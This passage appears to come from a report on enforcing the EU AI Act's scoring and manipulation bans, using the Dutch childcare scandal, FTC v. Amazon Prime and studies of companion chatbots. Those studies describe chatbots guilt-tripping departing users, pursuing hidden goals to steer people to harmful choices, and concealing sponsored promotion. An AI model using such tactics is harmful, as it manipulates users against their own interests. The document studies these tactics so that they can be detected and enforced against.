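The "unrelated context" condition is of limited use against the tax administration, which needed to know applicants' nationality to determine whether they were entitled to the benefit. The information about donations to mosques probably came from tax returns too, where people had claimed them as deductions. Tips from the police or neighbours, and notes about someone's mental health, are better examples of data from elsewhere. SyRI would have been the clearest case, because it was meant to combine data that agencies had collected for different purposes.

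The AP had already found that the tax administration disadvantaged foreign applicants without a reasonable and objective justification, which is very close to the ban's criterion of unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The automatic refusals of payment plans based on FSV are an even stronger case. Refusing a plan to someone whom officials had investigated and cleared cannot be proportionate, even if refusing one to a proven fraudster may be.

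The tax administration would have relied on the exclusion for lawful scoring. The ban does not affect evaluations for a specific, legitimate purpose that comply with EU and national law, and the Commission mentions fraud prevention as one such purpose. But the Commission expects the law to specify which data are relevant and to keep the consequences proportionate. The AP found that FSV's purposes were vague and that no law was precise enough to justify it. Such a finding under the GDPR would make the exclusion very hard to rely on.

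The same exclusion will usually protect SCHUFA. The Commission considers credit scores lawful if they are based on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and comply with consumer credit law, which forbids lenders from taking data from social networks. In its view, a score that used unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a home loan would be banned. A SCHUFA score based on missed payments is therefore safe, while one that fell because of the applicant's neighbourhood might not be. A landlord can probably use a credit score too, since a history of unpaid bills helps predict whether a tenant will pay the rent. The Danish guidance even allows a landlord to score tenants for access to the party room, as long as the data are noise complaints, damage and reports from the cleaners.

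### Why scoring suits privacy regulators

Manipulation is hard to document because the crucial event happens in someone's mind, whereas scoring usually leaves a record at each step, as an organisation collects data, calculates a score and treats the person accordingly. The AP could establish what the tax administration had done from scorecards, a copy of a database and explanations from officials, without psychological expertise.

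An investigator can also recalculate a score, whereas nobody can replay a person's decision without the manipulation. Suppose the childcare model selected 100 applications in one month, 30 of them from foreigners. The investigator removes the points for nationality and scores that month's applications again. If only 12 of the 30 are still among the top 100, the other 18 families were selected because of their nationality. To learn as much about Penny, the company would have had to assign users to different versions at random. The AP's decision does not include such a count. The regulator had the scorecards to make one, but it would also have needed the applications, which the tax administration may not have kept.

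Regulators also benefit from the rule that whoever runs a scoring system must justify it, which the Danish agency adopted from the Commission. The AP took a similar approach when it asked the tax administration why it needed nationality to detect organised fraud, and the tax administration could not explain.

Regulators will still need some statistical expertise. The Dutch case was easier to investigate because the scorecard listed nationality as an indicator. A model without that indicator could produce a similar result from postcodes and the distance to a childcare centre. The investigator would then have to compare how often the model selected different groups, and judge whether a real difference in the groups' errors explained the gap. Many privacy regulators already employ technologists who could do this, and a university statistician could help where needed.

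The AP's independence, which the GDPR guarantees, probably helped too. The AP twice fined a Dutch minister, which an agency inside a ministry might have found harder.

### Late, and on other people's evidence

These cases also show what privacy regulators did badly, or could not do:

| Case | Who exposed or challenged it | Time to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit | an informant | 4 years 7 months from the tip |
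| FSV | journalists at Trouw and RTL | about 25 months from the start of the investigation |
| SyRI | civil rights groups and a trade union | about 2 years in court |
| SCHUFA | a rejected loan applicant | more than 3 years from the regulator's refusal to act |

It was reasonable for the AP to rely on tips, since people on a secret list can hardly complain about it. Its delay in the childcare case is harder to defend. The AP received a specific allegation in April 2017 and a denial three months later, but did not inspect the department until 2019. If it had visited early, it might have obtained a scorecard while the model was still using nationality. The AP also had to wait for answers to ordinary questions. In 2019 it extended one deadline three times at the tax administration's request, and finally had to issue a formal demand.

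The two fines were small for a state. They totalled EUR 6.45 million, while the maximum for the most serious violation in each case was EUR 20 million. The FSV fine was less than EUR 14 for each person on the list. The money only moved from one part of the state to another, and none of it went to the victims. The political consequences were far greater. After a parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, ten months before the AP imposed its first fine.

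Continuous supervision may achieve more than the fines did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has supervised the tax administration more intensively since mid-2024 (*BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers*, 2026). As part of this, it reviewed how the tax administration organises data protection (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026). The AP also gave written advice on how to handle tips about possible tax violations lawfully, noting that the administration had almost stopped using them after it switched off FSV. An enforcer of the scoring ban should expect something similar, because officials who have seen one system condemned may also abandon lawful checks.

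Outsiders have also led the challenges to welfare scoring in France and Sweden. The French family benefits fund, CNAF, uses a model to score recipients and choose whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier versions, which gave higher scores to people with low incomes or without work. In October 2024 it joined Amnesty International and 13 other organisations in asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. No judgment appears to be public yet.

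In Sweden, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports examined a model that the social insurance agency used to select parents' claims for fraud checks. They reported in November 2024 that it wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency appears to have stopped using the model in 2025, after the privacy regulator, IMY, began looking into it.

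## Amazon Prime: how a consumer authority builds a manipulation case

A manipulation case, unlike a scoring case, needs evidence of what people would have decided without the manipulation. One of the fullest public records of an authority gathering such evidence comes from consumer law. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, accusing it of tricking people into joining Prime, its paid membership programme, and making it hard to leave. Amazon settled for USD 2.5 billion in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial, so no jury decided whether it had manipulated anyone.

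### One click to join, six to leave

Prime offers faster delivery, films and music for USD 14.99 a month or USD 139 a year. Most members start with a free trial that Amazon offers while they are paying for something else. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), one version of the offer took up a whole page, which shoppers could not avoid:

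- A large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase.
- A less prominent blue link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".
- The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

A shopper who clicked the orange button, thinking it was the next step in the checkout, became a Prime member. When the trial ended, Amazon charged the card it already had on file.

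Amazon internally called its online cancellation process "Iliad". On a computer, members had to find a button labelled "End Membership", which led to three more pages. These reminded them of the benefits they had used, offered other payment plans and finally let them cancel. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. Cancelling on a phone took at least eight clicks.

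Consumer groups criticised these designs before the authorities acted. The Norwegian Consumer Council, the privacy group EPIC and others did so more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). In Europe, their complaint led to talks between Amazon, the European Commission and national consumer authorities, and in July 2022 Amazon agreed to let members in the EU cancel in two clicks. Americans got a shorter process in spring 2023. They later also received refunds, which the European talks did not produce.

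### A leak opened the files

The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information in March 2021. It relied on Amazon to propose whose files to search, because an outsider had little way of knowing which of 1.5 million employees had worked on Prime's checkout pages. Amazon proposed eight people, out of about 500 who might have had relevant information. The FTC said two of them had done little work on the subject. After a year, the FTC had fewer than 9,000 documents.

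On 14 March 2022 Business Insider published leaked material about accidental sign-ups, and the FTC realised how much it had not received. It demanded far more, and Amazon replied that complying would take 30 months. The FTC also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business documents as confidential legal advice. This is one side's account, but it shows that a broad right to information is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know what to ask for. A regulator investigating a chatbot should probably start by asking for a list of the company's experiments and the names of the people who ran them.

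### What happened when Amazon made the page clearer

The best evidence came from Amazon's own attempts to make the sign-up page clearer. The complaint describes four rounds:

| Year | What Amazon did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | tested a "free trial" button, a plain "No Thanks" link and a clearer price on a small group of US customers | sign-ups fell and Amazon dropped the project |
| 2019 | executives read a memo reporting that customers "sign up without knowing they did" | a senior executive allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups" |
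| 2020 | introduced a clearer page in the US in September | subscriptions fell and executives reversed the changes in December |
| 2021 | a memo rejected clearer sign-up pages because of the "shock to business performance" | Amazon decided on changes in May, after the FTC's first demand |

If fewer people join when the page is clearer, the unclear page was probably changing decisions. But some of the lost customers may have understood the old page and found "free shipping" more tempting than "free trial". The public complaint doesn't state how far sign-ups fell or explain how Amazon chose the customers for the 2018 test, and the pandemic was also affecting online shopping in late 2020. A court would need the full data to know how many sign-ups the design had caused.

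These documents exist partly because two departments disagreed and each put its case in writing. Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers, and the design researchers partly by how many customer "frustrations" they removed. A chatbot company may have a similar dispute between its growth and safety staff, and an investigator should look for it.

### Surveys, usage figures and experts

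Amazon also asked people why they were cancelling. One answer was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In September 2020 the company estimated how many members did not know they had joined. The complaint blacks out both the figure for that answer and the estimate.

For cancellation, the FTC used data on what people did afterwards. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), many people who started to cancel but did not finish had not clicked a button to keep their membership, and they used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. This is good evidence that they had not decided to stay, because someone persuaded by the reminders would probably have watched a film or ordered something in that time.

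Amazon's evidence included testimony from several employees that only a small number of customers joined by accident. Its experts argued that the designs were common on the internet and that consumers could find and complete the cancellation process. Judge John Chun let Amazon use a consumer survey by Ronald Wilcox but excluded its dark patterns expert, Craig Rosenberg, because he lacked a reliable method (Swift, 2025, *Amazon loses 'dark patterns' expert in approaching trial against US FTC*). The FTC failed to exclude another Amazon expert, the marketing professor Donna Hoffman (MLex, 2025, *Amazon can keep marketing expert in US FTC 'dark patterns' case*).

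Koenig (2025) reports in *Former Workers Can Be Experts In FTC's Amazon Prime Trial* that four former Amazon employees who had worked on user experience could testify both as experts and about what they had seen. This is a practical idea for a small regulator, since such people know the product and understand how design affects users.

Building the case was expensive even for a large agency. In March 2025 an FTC lawyer asked to postpone the trial because of an "extremely severe resource shortfall", then withdrew the remark within hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Flip-Flops on Scant Resource Claim in Amazon Prime Case* (2025).

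### What the court decided

The FTC relied on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA. Under ROSCA, a company selling a subscription that renews unless the customer objects must:

1. disclose the important terms clearly before it obtains the customer's billing information
2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them
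3. provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Judge Chun had refused to dismiss the case in May 2024, reasoning that a reasonable consumer could misinterpret Amazon's disclosures and cancellation process, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. On 17 September 2025, five days before the trial, he decided part of the case, holding that ROSCA applies to Prime and that Amazon had broken the first rule by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms.

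He left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether people had given informed consent and whether the cancellation process was simple, because both sides had enough evidence on these questions. He also ruled that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon that the FTC proved (Morton, 2025, *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*). A jury would have had to decide whether a third, Russell Grandinetti, was also liable.

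The only violation the court established therefore concerned the order of the pages. Anyone could check that from screenshots, much as the French privacy regulator counted clicks on cookie banners. The manipulation was still an allegation after more than four years and a great deal of evidence about customers' behaviour.

### The settlement

The settlement required Amazon to pay a civil penalty of USD 1 billion and refunds of USD 1.5 billion. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unintentionally or had trouble cancelling, so the refunds average about USD 43 per person. FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges* explained that some members would automatically receive up to USD 51 and more than 30 million others could file claims.

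Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. These terms will apply for about a decade, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule*. The law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the two executives who settled paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

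Amazon did not admit that it had tricked anyone. It said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The size of the payment does not prove otherwise, because Amazon could have faced enormous penalties if it had lost. The law allows penalties of more than USD 53,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*, and the case involved millions of customers.

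### The consumer-law test in the EU

The EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national consumer authorities and courts apply. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and more generally any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The test of material distortion in the AI Act guidelines comes from this directive, except that the directive's test concerns a "transactional decision".

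Transactional decisions include more than purchases. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the term covers the decision to enter a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive adds decisions to keep scrolling through a feed or click on a link. On that reading, an authority could examine an app that keeps people talking late into the night, even if they never pay for anything.

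The standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. An authority can use its own judgement about how such a person would typically react, because the test is not a statistical one, according to the directive's preamble. If a practice is likely to affect only a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the authority considers the average member of that group instead.

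An authority only has to prove that a practice is likely to change people's decisions, not that it has changed anyone's. It can also prohibit a practice without proof of loss or intent. This lets it stop a misleading offer before many people have accepted it.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One is trying to rush people into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. Penny, the budgeting chatbot, does this when it invents a midnight deadline for a loan. An investigator could pose as a customer, wait until after midnight and ask for the same loan. If Penny still offered it, the authority would have most of its case without needing acceptance rates, experts or evidence about anyone's debts.

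The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, took a similar approach to the video game Fortnite. In 2024 it fined the game's maker, Epic Games, EUR 1.125 million for pressuring children to buy things, partly with countdown timers on items that often stayed on sale after the timers ran out.

### Compass Banca: average consumers have biases

For practices outside the blacklist, companies could argue that a well-informed and circumspect person would not fall for a design trick. The Court of Justice limited that argument in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22) on 14 November 2024.

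Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, considered this an aggressive practice because customers might think they could not get the loan without the insurance. The Italian Council of State asked the Court whether the average consumer is perfectly rational or has limited information and cognitive biases, and so may react differently depending on how a seller presents an offer.

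The Court kept the traditional definition of the average consumer but added that constraints such as cognitive biases may still impair that consumer's decisions. To find a particular practice unfair, an authority must show that it was likely to distort behaviour materially, not just that it affected a bias. Selling a loan and insurance together is therefore not always unfair. If the authority establishes unfairness, it may require a reasonable pause between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

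This also helps an enforcer of the AI Act, because the test is the same. A regulator can use research on defaults or time pressure without claiming that Penny's users are unusually foolish, but it must still connect that research to the messages Penny sends.

Unlike consumer law, the AI Act requires significant harm, and its guidelines allow an enforcer to consider a specific individual when a system tailors its messages. For a case like Prime, the harm condition would be the greater obstacle. A charge of USD 14.99 is only a nuisance to most people, so an enforcer would have to argue that small losses become significant when they affect 35 million customers. The Danish guidance allows for that kind of argument. The enforcer would also have to show that AI was involved. Amazon personalised the sign-up page using information such as the items in the shopper's basket, but simple rules can do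 that without AI.

### How many decisions can a dark pattern change?

Published experiments can help to show that a design is likely to distort decisions. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested sign-up screens on nearly 2,000 American adults. They told participants, falsely, that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free for six months and then billed monthly. They then randomly assigned people to one of three ways of accepting or declining it:

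| Version | What participants saw | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | a simple choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild | acceptance marked as recommended, extra steps to decline, loaded wording | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | the mild version, followed by compulsory pages about identity theft and a confusing question | 41.9% |

Raising the monthly price from about USD 9 to USD 39 made no significant difference. The aggressive version angered many participants, but the mild one caused little backlash. A sensible company would therefore prefer mild tricks, which also give an authority fewer complaints to work with.

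Because the assignment was random, the experiment shows roughly how many decisions the design changed. Assuming the design led nobody to decline who would otherwise have accepted, about 56% of those who accepted the mild version would have declined the neutral one, as would 73% of those who accepted the aggressive version. Both figures would satisfy even the Danish requirement that an individual would probably have decided differently. However, the participants were answering a survey about an invented product, so the results can support a case about Prime or Penny but cannot replace data on real customers.

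A sweep of European online shops gives an idea of how common such designs are. Consumer authorities from 23 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 399 shops for three kinds of dark pattern, and the European Commission published the results in January 2023. They found at least one in 148 shops, or 37%:

- 42 shops used fake countdown timers.
- 54 steered customers towards particular choices, such as a subscription or a more expensive product, through design or language.
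- 70 hid important information or made it hard to see, and 23 of these did so to get people into a subscription.

The authorities also checked 102 of the shops' apps and found such patterns in 27. They did not measure how many customers the designs misled. A sweep is an easy way to find companies to investigate, though less so for chatbots that use a manipulative technique only rarely.

### Consumer authorities and privacy regulators compared

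| | Consumer authority | Privacy regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Usual evidence | sales screens, test purchases, complaints, sometimes customer data | databases, impact assessments, records of data use |
| What it has to show | a practice likely to change a consumer's decision, or one on the blacklist | an unlawful or unfair use of personal data |
| Main remedies | changes to the sales practice, fines, promises of refunds | changes to or a ban on data processing, erasure, fines |
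| Whom it can act against | traders dealing with consumers | almost anyone who processes personal data, including public bodies |

The greatest practical difference for victims is compensation. A privacy regulator cannot order it under the GDPR, so people usually have to go to court. EU consumer law gives victims of unfair practices a right to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. In cross-border cases, authorities can also accept a trader's promise to repay customers, but few European authorities could secure anything like the FTC's USD 1.5 billion. Since 2023, approved consumer organisations in most EU countries have also been able to bring collective claims, including under the GDPR.

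Consumer authorities are generally better placed to prove distortion, and some employ behavioural economists. Privacy regulators have the advantage when the trick depends on what a company knows about someone. A consumer investigator posing as a Penny customer might not notice that Penny waits until users are overdrawn, but a privacy investigator would see it in the account data.

Neither privacy regulators nor consumer authorities have much experience with psychological harm. A court cannot calculate the harm from emotional dependence on a companion chatbot the way it can calculate what an unwanted Prime membership cost. Consumer law lets an authority avoid this problem because it does not require significant harm.

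The main limitation of consumer law is that it covers only traders' dealings with consumers, which excludes scoring by public bodies and Cambridge Analytica's political advertisements. A consumer authority that enforced all three of the AI Act's bans would have to learn to investigate government, much as a privacy regulator would have to learn about persuasion.

### Consumer authorities turn to chatbots

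Consumer authorities have begun to investigate AI chatbots, mostly over what companies tell users. In June 2025 Italy's AGCM opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent information. It closed the case around the turn of the year after the company promised clearer warnings, so it did not have to decide whether DeepSeek had broken the law. AGCM and the Garante had both dealt with DeepSeek within a year, and neither had examined whether it manipulates people.

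In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, design and approve characters, and test for harm before and after launch. The answers would have filled many of the gaps in the Garante's file on Replika. But the orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

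American states have gone further under their own consumer laws. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for allegedly presenting chatbots as mental health tools, and in January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI over harm to children. Misleading marketing is easier to prove than dependence, because an investigator can compare an advertisement with the product. But a misleading marketing claim does not cover a chatbot that is honestly advertised as a friend and then exploits the user's attachment to it.

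### Working together

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of expertise is to give both jobs to one authority. The FTC enforces consumer law and some privacy rules, and in 2022 it used both against Epic Games. The company agreed to pay USD 275 million over children's privacy in Fortnite and USD 245 million in refunds for designs that led players to make unwanted purchases. EU countries generally give the jobs to separate authorities, partly because the GDPR requires privacy regulators to be independent.

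An authority can still take into account a breach of law that another authority enforces, if it consults that authority. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken the GDPR, but must cooperate with the privacy regulator and may not contradict its decisions. The ruling was about competition law, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a consumer authority that wanted to use a GDPR breach as evidence of an unfair practice.

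In some countries, regulators cooperate routinely. The Dutch privacy, consumer, financial and media regulators have shared a platform for digital supervision since 2021. Britain has a similar forum, and in 2023 its privacy regulator and its competition and consumer authority published a joint paper on website designs that both consider harmful. The paper makes it harder for companies to claim that one regulator approves of a design the other condemns.

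International networks of consumer authorities and privacy regulators also coordinated a sweep in 2024. The consumer authorities checked 642 websites and apps that sell subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on 76% of them. The privacy regulators checked just over 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one on 97%, partly because they counted long and complicated privacy policies as possible dark patterns.

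Joint work on Penny would have to go further than a sweep. The consumer authority could run the test conversations and decide which sales figures to demand, while the privacy regulator traced the overdraft data. They would need to agree at the start who would request each document and whether both could use it, because confidentiality rules may stop one from giving its file to the other. Methods are easier to share, since a privacy regulator that has never tested a sales practice can ask its consumer counterpart to help write the test even if the two never open a case together.

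## Farewell messages in companion apps: how researchers detect manipulation

Researchers have already tried much of what an authority would have to do to prove that a chatbot manipulates people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, then tested in experiments whether such replies keep people talking. Goodbyes are convenient to study because the user has just announced a decision to leave. If the user then stays, the reply may have changed that decision.

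### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Most of these apps earn more when people use them longer. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, served as a contrast.

An AI model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye that the researchers had written in advance. They saved the app's next reply and started again with a new account or a fresh conversation, until they had 200 replies from each app. Two of the authors then sorted the replies into six tactics:

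| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | writes as if the user needs its permission to leave | 13% |
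| Ignoring the goodbye | carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The researchers' average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. With 200 replies per app, these rates are fairly rough. Replika's true rate is probably between 25% and 37%, and Flourish's could be as high as 1.5%.

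The two raters agreed almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.91 for every app on a scale where 1 is full agreement. This shows they applied the same definitions, but not that the definitions match the law's. One message counted as a tactic asks whether the user is leaving already, which a friend might also ask. An enforcer would have to decide which of the six tactics undermine free choice, and should use raters who have no stake in the result.

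On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters. Character.ai advertises that its users create millions of characters, so a company might blame a clingy reply on whoever wrote the character. An investigator could test this by creating a new character with a neutral description. If its replies are clingy too, the behaviour probably comes from the company's own model or instructions.

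In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of very long ones. Heavy users, who are the most likely to become dependent, may therefore get these replies most often.

### Do the replies keep people talking?

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

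After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.02. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and 0.8 counts as large. Even with the weakest tactic, in which the chatbot begged the user not to leave because it existed only for them, people stayed for 42 seconds (d = 0.38).

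Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after each of the five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. This suggests that the replies worked against people's wishes, but also that people spent part of the extra time just saying a second, more polite goodbye, so an enforcer should count only messages that resume the conversation.

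The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while the most effective reply opened a new subject. A company's lawyers would notice this weakness in the comparison, since an unfinished story can prompt questions without any manipulation. A better experiment would add an honest offer, such as asking whether the user wants to see the recipe they discussed earlier. If the vague hint kept far more people in the chat than the honest offer did, the company could not attribute the effect to ordinary conversation.

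In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. It evidently works without an emotional bond, so these experiments provide little evidence about what happens to people who have one.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and judged the company behind it. The begging and coercive replies made them much more inclined to quit the app, warn others and hold the company liable. The hint had no significant effect on any of these. An authority that waits for complaints would therefore miss the hint, the most effective tactic, much as it would miss mild dark patterns. In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas suggested that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

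### Technique and behaviour, but not harm

For the manipulation ban, the recorded replies are good evidence of the techniques the apps use, because they came from apps that anyone could download. Users can read every word, so the tactics fit the AI Act's "purposefully manipulative" techniques better than its "subliminal" ones, to which De Freitas and colleagues liken them.

The experiments are good evidence that the technique can change a decision, which the European Commission's test of material distortion requires. They do not show how many users of Replika or Talkie stayed longer, because the participants were paid and talked to a different chatbot.

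The ban requires significant harm, which the study does not show. The strongest tactic kept people in the app for an extra 82 seconds. If that happened every day and the effect never wore off, it would add up to about eight hours a year, which is annoying but hardly significant harm. The researchers leave psychological harm to future studies. An enforcer would have to link the tactic to something worse, such as heavy spending, lost sleep or dependence.

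Research on companion apps in general gives mixed support for such a claim. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom took it again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But people may also turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already weakening, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not take the second survey.

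### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim can change what people choose. They gave 233 people invented problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. Some participants got advice from a neutral chatbot and others from one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option.

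The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic choice. The 2,012 participants picked an e-book that they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest.

In the largest trial, Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss a policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which argued for one side. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

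In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot no goal beyond advising people. Participants talked to the chatbot, to another person or to nobody, then decided how much of a possible GBP 97 lottery prize to give to charity.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | neutral chatbot or hidden goal | 28% or 61% switched to a harmful option (h = 0.68) |
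| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | neutral chatbot or hidden goal | 13% or 42% switched to a harmful option (h = 0.68) |
| Salvi and colleagues | chatbot that lists sponsored books first, or one that also promotes them | 27% or 61% chose a sponsored book |
| Akbulut and colleagues | information cards or chatbot with a goal | the chatbot changed more minds on investments and policies, with mixed results on supplements |
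| Maier and colleagues | no advice or chatbot without a goal | average gift of GBP 30 or GBP 26, no significant difference |

Cohen's h is an effect size for the difference between two percentages, and 0.5 counts as medium. The abstract by Sabour and colleagues gives different figures for purchases, 36% and 62%, but their effect size matches the figures in the table.

The chatbot's goal seems to matter more than the conversation itself. The chatbot without a goal did not change donations. Listing sponsored books first in a chat sold no more of them than a search page did, until the researchers told the model to promote them. Sabour and colleagues also gave one version of their chatbot a list of psychological tactics, but it did no better than the version with only the hidden goal. An investigator should therefore first ask what the company told or trained its system to achieve. For Penny,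 the budgeting chatbot, that would be the instruction to maximise commissions.

Counting manipulative messages cannot replace measuring what people do. In the policy discussions, Gemini used tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency in 30% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 9% when they gave it only a goal. Yet it was often equally persuasive in both cases, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. PolyBuzz's high rate of manipulative goodbyes therefore does not prove that it retains users better than Chai does.

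Labels also did little. When Salvi and colleagues warned people and marked the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one. When they told the model to hide its intent, 41% chose one, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had promoted. The Danish test requires that a person would probably have decided differently without the AI system. Assuming the sales talk put nobody off, it was responsible for about 56% of the sponsored choices in the ordinary version but only 34% in the concealed one. Read literally, the test would therefore cover the ordinary version but not the concealed one, even though the concealed promotion was harder to detect.

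None of these trials shows significant harm. The books cost USD 7.40 on average, and the harmful purchases were imaginary. No ethical trial could show significant harm, because researchers may not cause participants real harm in order to measure it, as Akbulut and colleagues explain when discussing the AI Act's harm condition. Their study also had no group that talked to an even-handed chatbot, so its results don't separate the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary persuasion.

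### Do subliminal messages work?

The manipulation ban lists subliminal techniques first, but there is little evidence that they change important decisions. They do have small effects in the laboratory. *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* reports that after a symbol flashes by too fast to notice, people press the matching button slightly sooner and a non-matching one slightly later.

By contrast, Trappey pooled earlier studies of shopping in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* and found a correlation of 0.0585 between subliminal advertising and what people chose. At that correlation, the advertising explains about 0.3% of the variation in choices.

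Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a larger effect on behaviour (d = 0.37) across 351 studies, and the effect remained after several checks for unpublished failures. But they combined hidden stimuli with visible ones, such as words in a puzzle, so the figure doesn't measure subliminal influence alone. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, reanalysed experiments with briefly flashed words that were meant to be hidden and found that participants noticed them more often than chance would explain. Whether subliminal information influences behaviour remains one of the most controversial questions in psychology, according to *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*.

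A hidden image would be easy to prove, since anyone can record a screen and check it frame by frame. But the company could reply that the image had no effect. Even if the company's objective were enough to prove distortion, the enforcer would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, which is hard if the technique barely works.

### Tests that anyone can run

An authority could combine these methods into one procedure. Its first five steps require no legal power over the company, so a university or a consumer group could carry them out too:

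1. Write down in advance which tactics count, what a neutral reply looks like and how many conversations to hold. Otherwise investigators may be tempted to define manipulation as whatever the app happened to say.
2. Open test accounts that differ in only one respect, such as the user's age, mood or subscription.
3. Hold many conversations from the same script, and save each one with the date and the version of the app. Two hundred conversations measure a rate to within about seven percentage points. Run the script on a comparison app as well.
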